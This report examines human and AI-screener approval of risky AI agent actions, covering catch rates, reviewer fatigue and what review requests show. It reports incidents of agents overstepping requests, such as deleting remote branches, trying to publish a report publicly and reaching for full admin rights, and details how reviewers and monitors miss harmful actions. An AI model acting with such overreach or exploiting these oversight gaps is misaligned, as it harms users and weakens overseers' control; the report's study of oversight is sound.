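# Human Review of High-Risk AI Actions: Throughput, Reviewer Fatigue and What a Review Request Should Show

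## How an approval gate works

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and sometimes spend money. Some of these actions can do damage, so many companies make their agents stop at an approval gate, a point where a risky action waits until a person allows or refuses it. That person, the reviewer, may be the agent's own user or a member of a review team. Whoever sets up a gate has to consider how much it will slow the work and whether the reviewer will notice a bad action.

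For example, a company might use agents to maintain its servers. One agent, assigned to free disk space on a nearly full machine, finds that a fourteen-month-old copy of a customer database is taking up most of the space. It proposes to delete the copy.

### The life of one request

At this point the model has only produced a line of text that names a tool (delete) and a target (the file). Nothing happens to the copy until a separate program runs that line. Every approval gate depends on that program being able to hold the line back.

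The proposal goes first to a screener, which is software that uses fixed rules or its own AI model to allow each action, block it or escalate it to a person for a decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order of checks. Rules that forbid actions come first and override all others. Rules that permit low-risk actions come next, to reduce unnecessary review requests, and anything that neither set covers goes to a human. These are standing rules, which the company sets in advance for a whole class of actions. Each class is set to "allow", "ask" or "never". At the server company, reading a log file is set to "allow" and switching off backups is set to "never". Deleting anything from a database server is set to "ask", so this request goes to a person.

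The agent then pauses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an asynchronous interruption, so no reviewer has to be present when it happens. The software records the agent's state as pending and resumes only when it receives an answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one way to build this in its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. The workflow issues a token that identifies the paused task, then stops. A separate approval application shows the case to the reviewer and returns the token marked as a success or a failure.

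The review request is everything the reviewer sees about the action they have to decide on. It may come by email or chat message, and it waits behind whatever else is in the queue. Review time is how long the reviewer works on one request, while response time also includes the wait beforehand and so measures how long the request holds up the agent. If a request waits 40 minutes while the reviewer is at lunch, and the reviewer then takes 2 minutes to decide, the review time is 2 minutes and the response time is 42.

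*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes three possible outcomes when a company's agent requests approval for an action. Approval lets the action run and rejection ends it. If nobody answers in time, the software ends the action or keeps it on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured it. For unanswered requests, AWS suggests asking a second reviewer or a manager, or else defaulting to a safe option, usually blocking the action. It also recommends logging who decided, when, and about what.

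Suppose the reviewer refuses, because the copy is the only record of how customer accounts looked before a migration. The agent gets the refusal back, ideally with the reason, and has to change course. It could compress old logs, or report that it cannot free enough space. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes an instruction for this moment: find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, also lets the agent try again, but not forever. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, three refusals in a row or twenty in one session stop the agent and bring in the human, in case a confused or hijacked agent keeps pushing toward the same outcome. (In both products the refusals in question come from an AI screener, though an agent faces much the same choice after a person's no.)

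### Approving actions, approving plans, watching, checking

In the database request, a person approves a single action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build software around models, calls this pre-execution approval. It is precise, since the reviewer sees the actual command and file, but it interrupts their work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a programmer who asks for a rewrite of one login module and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and outside call.

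Approving a whole plan requires far fewer pauses. The server agent would list what it intends to do (remove temporary files, compress logs, delete obsolete backups), and a person would approve it all at once. One pause might then cover an afternoon's work. But "obsolete backups" doesn't specify which backups the agent would delete, and the agent may not have known about the database copy when it wrote the plan. Wang and colleagues note that new sub-goals emerge during the work, so a user cannot specify every permission beforehand. People do seem to treat plans differently from single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may see a plan as a draft and expect to send it back.

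A person can also watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) notes that the literature calls this human-on-the-loop, and uses human-in-the-loop when a person is part of the decision itself. OpenAI's system card for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, described a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Watching suits work slow enough for a person to follow, but a delete command may well finish before anyone has read it.

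A person can also check the result afterwards, which works for actions that can be undone. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without asking for approval, and points out that programmers can review those edits in version control, which stores earlier versions of their files. The database copy has no earlier version to restore, so the company would discover the loss too late to reverse it.

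### What makes an action high-risk

An action is high-risk if nobody can undo it, it reaches outside the user's own systems, it uses special privileges, or it affects other people. Anthropic has published an incident of each kind from inside the company. The first and last incidents come from its account of how it built its screener, and the other two come from its later announcement.

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out a set by pattern and issued a delete, which was irreversible. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
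- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data. The agent reached for a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It could have been a colleague's.

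None of this requires a malicious agent. Each looks like ordinary problem-solving that went past what the user had asked for.

The properties overlap. Deleting the database copy is irreversible, and it also affects other people if another team draws its reports from that copy. The same command can also be harmless in one place and destructive in another. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting all the .tmp files in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the project uses those files, so it can't be determined from a list of forbidden commands. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* gives permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process as examples from other industries.

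Huang and Zhou reduce the classification to reversibility and impact: whether anyone can undo the action, and how much damage it does if it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds uncertainty as a third factor. Under its rule, an action goes to a person if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend on its own. The probability test catches different cases from the other two, since an agent can be unsure about an easily reversed edit but confident about a deletion that ruins the company.

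### How current products arrange approval

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent runs. Sixteen let users restrict the agent, for example to particular folders or networks, and 14 let users write policies. Many systems do more than one of these.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, offers two kinds of approval. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an employee who asks an HR agent for time off. With user confirmation, the simpler kind, the employee sees what the agent is about to submit and presses Confirm or Reject. With return of control, the agent hands the action back to the surrounding application, which shows the employee an editable form. The employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date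 and submits the form. The application then carries out the request itself.

Editing carries a risk because the agent checks the leave balance before it hands over. If the employee then changes three days to a hundred, only the application's own checks can stop the request. Editing is still attractive for the server company, because the best answer to "delete this copy?" may be "move it to cheaper storage", which a reviewer can't choose with a yes/no button.

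In a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency, Microsoft argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Its example was AI approvals in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. A customer writes instructions and approval criteria for an AI stage and, according to Microsoft, can combine that stage with human ones. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments from the consultation and reports that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta also asked for human oversight that scales with the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. These companies are software vendors, so their agreement is stronger evidence of where products are heading than of what works.

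Coding agents have gone furthest in this direction. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and needs approval to act outside it. Since April 2026, a second AI agent has been able to give that approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the result with a snapshot from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three ended with a question to a human.

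Anthropic made a similar arrangement the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Fixed rules allow reads and edits within the project, an AI model screens most other actions, and the software returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Users can still choose a mode that asks for their approval or one that skips the prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny an action apply in every mode. Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe quickly became outdated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the server company's agents make changes of this kind.

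Smaller deployments often use location to decide which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that lets agents read freely and edit files inside the user's project folders. Agents need approval to submit a computing job. They also need it to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unnoticed change to a configuration file there could alter their permissions.

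### Harm, delay and human time

All of these designs trade off the harm they let through, the delay they add and the human time they use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares permission designs on similar measures: how much overreach each one blocks, how many required actions still get done, how many prompts appear and how long people spend on them.

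These round numbers for the server company illustrate the trade-off. Each agent works an average of 10 minutes between requests, and a reviewer spends 2 minutes on each request. The base rate, meaning the share of requests that are harmful, is 1 in 1,000.

With one agent and a reviewer who always starts each review at once, a full cycle takes 12 minutes, and the agent spends 2 of them waiting. It sends 5 requests an hour, or 40 in an eight-hour day, which take up 80 minutes of the reviewer's time. The reviewer's utilisation, the share of working time spent on requests, is about 17%. With enough agents, the reviewers limit how much work gets done.

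At 40 requests a day, a harmful one turns up about once in 25 working days. Put differently, the reviewer works through 1,000 requests, more than 33 hours of reading, to meet one that deserves a no. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 999 times in 1,000, so the share of correct decisions says almost nothing about a reviewer. The useful figure is the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer (or a screener) refuses. It gives the harm let through:

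harmful actions let through = number of requests × base rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the reviewer caught 80% of harmful actions, one harmful action would still get through in every 5,000 requests, or about every 125 working days for a single agent.

The company can change these numbers, but each change has a drawback. A standing "allow" for half of the requests halves the human time, but any harmful action in that half runs without review. Adding reviewers shortens the queue but raises the wage bill. Stricter reviewers may catch more harmful actions, but they will probably also make more false refusals, which are refusals of actions that were harmless and wanted. The agent then loses time looking for another route or leaves useful work undone. The catch rate also depends on the number of requests because of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person approves more and more of them.

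## What people catch when they approve agents' actions

Anthropic measured a catch rate directly in 2026, before it made an AI screener the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, Claude Code's form of review request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

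Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The screener blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that it allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows from those figures:

| | Screener blocked | Screener allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
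| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This matters to a company that wants to use both a screener and a person. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the screener allowed, they would have caught 6 more, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had been able to overrule the screener's blocks, they would have let 800 of the 937 through. (A person who knows that a screener has flagged a command would probably look harder. Nobody had warned these testers.)

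At the server company, a single agent makes a harmful request about every 25 working days. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of these, one would get through about every 29 working days, so 80 minutes of review a day would add about four working days between accidents. If the reviewer caught 89%, one would get through about every 227 working days.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the screener's rate stayed flat.

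### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it makes the screener and published the experiment in the announcement that made the screener the default. It doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands, or whether its engineers had already tuned the screener on similar ones. Still, with this many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, and the choice of commands would have to be very biased to account for a gap of 75 points.

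Reviewers elsewhere may not do as badly. The testers had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that a deletion in a test environment would hurt nobody. Someone responsible for a company's customer database would probably take more care, though the experiment can't show how much more. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The results also depend on their skills, since a command is only "clearly dangerous" to someone who can read it. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text of the announcement but as "paid developers" in its chart.

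People can do much better when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two threats in three. The players expected threats because they had chosen a game about spotting them, whereas the testers had no particular reason to expect any. Some of the game's prompts were also ambiguous, such as one about a settings file that is harmless on some machines but contains passwords for online services on others. The game is informal evidence, but it suggests that 13.6% reflects routine approval more than a limit on what people can recognise.

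The fall from 17% to 5% calls for more caution than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people and don't show any individual's decline. Anthropic says only that the command appeared "partway through" and doesn't mention randomising its position. If testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts before the planted one, the late group would contain more careless people from the start. The decline may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

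Because each tester saw only one command, it's also impossible to tell whether a few testers were always alert or all of them were alert some of the time. This matters for staffing a review team, because a second reviewer raises the combined catch rate to about 25% if each reviewer independently catches 13.6%, but adds very little if all reviewers miss the same commands.

A catch rate should be reported with a false refusal rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. Anthropic doesn't give a false refusal rate for the experiment. Its earlier evaluation, published in March 2026, found that the screener blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, so the screener wasn't reaching high catch rates by refusing at random.

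The March evaluation also included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The screener missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands in August. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because with only 52 cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic strengthened the screener between the two tests. But real cases may be harder to catch, because they often look like reasonable next steps, whereas planted commands are unrelated to the task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screener had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

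Some of those 52 actions are in the collection because an employee refused them, so attentive people were catching at least some of the agents' mistakes. Anthropic concedes that switching to the screener is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Why approval rates mislead

Most companies won't have run an experiment like this, but they will have logs of how often people approve actions. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Anthropic takes the later number as a sign that many users are approving prompts by reflex.

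An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. Of 1,000 requests at the server company, one is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only that one, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. A third, who refuses 30 requests at random, has a rate of 97% and looks the strictest, but has only a 3% chance of catching the harmful request.

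An approval rate of 97% is therefore compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 times as many as are harmful, presumably because the agent misunderstood them or they changed their minds.

The base rate for Claude Code's prompts may of course be different. One related figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which the company's own model classified nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its technology. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A reviewer who refused every one of those would still approve 99.2% of actions. (Many of the million were probably too trivial for anyone to review, so the share among actual review requests is likely to be higher.)

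Users reject far more plans (39%) than single requests, perhaps partly because a plan contains more actions to object to. If each action has a 3% chance of drawing an objection, independently of the others, a plan with 16 actions has a 39% chance of drawing at least one. Users could therefore produce these figures without reading plans any more closely than single requests.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are wearing them down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost any instruction, which is nearly as permissive. (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or of those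 with a rule.) About 62% of users had at some point skipped prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

More experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

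That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to be about steering the work. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 65% step in when the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who interrupts often may still fail to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

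Switching off approval prompts does lead to damage, although the available cases can't be used to estimate how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 reports. In 31 reports, the person had seen a prompt, but it didn't make the command's effect clear.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the screener in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each session on two scales. The first measured the severity of any harm, from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

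Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% with the screener, and there was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, the users had chosen which group they were in. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the screener was released as a research preview in March and became generally available only on 10 July. In May and June, anyone using it had turned it on, while manual approval was the default. Early adopters may have had better backups, safer projects or more practice at giving instructions.

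The flagging could also produce a gap by itself. Suppose each mode led to 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 380 sessions with manual approval and 1,000 with the screener, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that the screener had blocked. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions, even though both modes led to the same number of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because agents under the screener work longer without stopping and so have more opportunities to do damage in each session.

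The comparison is weak evidence that the screener prevents harm. It is somewhat better evidence that serious harm occurs in real sessions under manual approval, although a user's own "allow" rule may have let an action run without an approval prompt.

### Checking without finding the fault

The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have barely read the planted command, but people who take their time can miss things too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 36 participants, who each oversaw a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In each task, the agent wrote a function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect. The researchers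 had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

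| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence capable of exposing the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39%. Almost everyone did some checking, but the most common reason they missed defects was that their checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, the result that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the participant didn't understand what it meant.

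In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Measuring activity by clicks and keystrokes could therefore make better reviewers look idle.

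Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

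Participants were judging finished code, which is a different job from allowing or refusing a command. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort, which was probably also a problem in Anthropic's experiment.

A reviewer at an approval gate could fail in the same way. The reviewer at the server company could confirm that the database copy is fourteen months old, that it is on the right machine and that the disk is nearly full. These facts are all relevant, but they wouldn't reveal that the copy is the only record of customer accounts from before the migration. The reviewer would have to think to ask whether another copy exists.

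### What people weigh when they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle requests to approve agents' actions, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Few described fully assessing what a command would do. They relied on quicker signs: how much the action could affect, whether it fitted the task, whether they had seen something like it before, and where the agent was running.

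Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most were also more willing to grant access if the environment was controlled or isolated (82.2%) or if there were clear limits on what the agent could reach (81.3%). Most were less likely to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or to approve something that didn't match the task (67.3%). More than half would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative rights (56.1%), but only 23.4% would never allow deletion.

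These rules are sensible, and they would catch the agent that asked one interviewee for permission to delete the whole C drive. They work less well on the database copy, because the deletion fits the task, the agent has named a single file, and the reviewer has probably approved similar deletions before. The deletion is dangerous because of a fact about the file that the reviewer wouldn't learn from any of the quick signs.

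In the survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Many look at one part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and when the request is unexpected (63.6%).

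If Anthropic's testers had behaved like that, many more of them should have stopped at an unexpected and clearly dangerous command. The two groups aren't the same people, and the testers had less to lose, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of what reviewers say about their own care. Salerno and colleagues also think that the 33.6% who admitted becoming less careful over time is probably an underestimate. Their respondents came from professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

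Being careful in general doesn't seem to be enough either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about problems seems unlikely to make people careless. Perhaps developers who hand over more of their work both hear about more problems and get more approval requests.

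Developers who regularly inspected the exact changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the exact changes gives a person something concrete to check.

All this makes it hard to tell why someone keeps approving the same kind of request. They may have decided that such requests are safe, or they may be tired or behind schedule, and the approvals look the same in a log. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of the generated work.

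Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software shouldn't stop sending review requests solely because a reviewer has repeatedly approved them. Suppose the server company's reviewer has approved forty deletions of old log files, the last thirty without reading the requests. A system that learned from those clicks might treat them as consent to delete old files in general, and let an agent delete the database copy without sending anyone a request.

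## Why scrutiny falls as requests pile up

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% over a session. Fatigue may be only part of the reason, because at least five things can make a reviewer less careful. Attention wanes during a long watch, and people stop reading prompts that look alike. They also miss things that rarely happen, check a machine less once it has proved reliable, and hurry when work is waiting. Most of these could affect even a well-rested reviewer, so more breaks may not be enough.

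### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for hours, looking for the blips of German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, reports that they missed more blips as a shift went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He built a clock whose hand moved in small, regular steps and asked people to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

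*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline, and so could telling people how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that, on average, people became worse at telling signals from everything else, with an effect size of 0.71 (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large).

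That figure may overstate the loss of ability, because people can also miss more signals when they become more reluctant to report one. Suppose a reviewer starts out refusing 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and an hour later refuses 63% and 0.5%. In the standard model, the reviewer still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to refuse. A test with 50 harmless requests would hardly reveal this, since the expected number of false refusals would fall only from 1 to 0.25. The increase in missed harmful requests would be much easier to see, so the reviewer would seem to have become worse at recognising them. Klein and Feltmate conclude that this problem affects many experiments, though they don't think it accounts for every loss of ability.

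Airport baggage screening resembles an approval gate more than Mackworth's clock does, because the screener must decide on every bag. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 screeners at an international airport who worked for up to 60 minutes with 19 who kept to the usual limit. Over four months, the two groups inspected 436,512 images. Software inserted pictures of weapons into some of the images and recorded whether the screener noticed.

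The groups caught almost the same share, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when images came quickly. An earlier airport study described by Buser and colleagues found the same pattern. When images came at more than 5.4 a minute, detection fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour.

The screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, and they averaged 35 minutes. They also got immediate feedback on the inserted weapons, which was one of Mackworth's remedies. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test with 71 professional screeners in which those who worked for an hour without a break detected as much as those who rested for 10 minutes after every 20. The screeners who worked without a break did report more distress.

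A reviewer at the server company who spends 2 minutes on each request can handle at most 30 an hour, far fewer than the busy screeners handle. Time on task alone probably explains little of what such a reviewer misses, though it may matter more for someone clicking through several prompts a minute. Buser and colleagues suggest that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes would suit most screeners. But they also found that differences between individuals explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. A company might therefore gain more from choosing its reviewers well than from timing their breaks.

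### Prompts that look alike

Someone who has dismissed the same box fifty times can recognise it by its shape and answer before reading it. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, differing in wording and appearance, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most people about what they were agreeing to. Polite requests and buttons that stressed a free choice made users less likely to consent, while a closer resemblance to a software licence agreement made them more likely to. More than half answered in under eight seconds, too little time to read the text. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one.

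People heed some warnings more often than this. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, observed how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was that the browser couldn't confirm its connection to a site was secure, 33% continued in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

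Repetition may account for part of that gap. Firefox could remember an exception for a site, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. Akhawe and Felt also found that Chrome users clicked through the most common type of connection error faster and more often than other types. But many such errors come from harmless sites that are badly configured, and people may have learned, correctly, that the most common type rarely matters. A high click-through rate, like a high approval rate, therefore doesn't show that people decided badly.

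CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that the researchers recommended limiting the number of warnings people see. For the server company, that means not asking again about actions it has deliberately decided to allow, and making a request to delete a database copy look different from the previous thirty requests to delete old logs.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses to repeated warnings over a working week. Their attention fell as the warnings repeated and only partly recovered overnight.

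### Harm that hardly ever happens

People also become worse at finding something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, is that people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon out of habit.

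Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained US airport screeners several sets of bags. As Hopkin recounts in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. Screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement lasted when the objects became scarce again.

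At the server company, 0.1% of requests are harmful, a lower rate than in most of these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which some items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of those, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. These results may not apply to a reviewer reading one short command, because the players were searching cluttered pictures. They are probably more relevant to a long plan or script with one destructive line.

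Being told how rare targets are seems to affect people's decisions less than seeing it for themselves. Buser told screeners what share of the bags would contain a threat, but they kept adjusting their decisions during the first 20 minutes as they saw the bags. When threats were rare, they became less willing to report one. This could reduce detection over a session even if the screeners weren't tired. Similarly, a tester who expects some dangerous commands but sees fifty harmless ones has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too.

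Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these and reports more success with adding extra targets. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, of which 10% contained a T. Adding 50 screens that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts on the original screens. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

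However, when participants had to look for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra screens. If this holds for review requests, planted test requests about deleted databases would do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password. The extra targets may also cause false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets increased both false alarms and detections in an earlier experiment.

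A company can also make harmful requests a larger share of the queue by removing harmless ones, though it is hard to know which requests are harmless. If standing rules could safely allow 900 of every 1,000 requests, the reviewer would see one harmful request in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

These causes overlap and are hard to separate in practice. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, rarity causes many of these misses by giving people little to hold their attention.

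### A machine that is usually right

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The participants had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who only monitored the engines caught nearly all of them.

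Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this and later work. They found that both experts and beginners check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't prevent this. They distinguish this complacency from automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice or fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions didn't reliably prevent automation bias.

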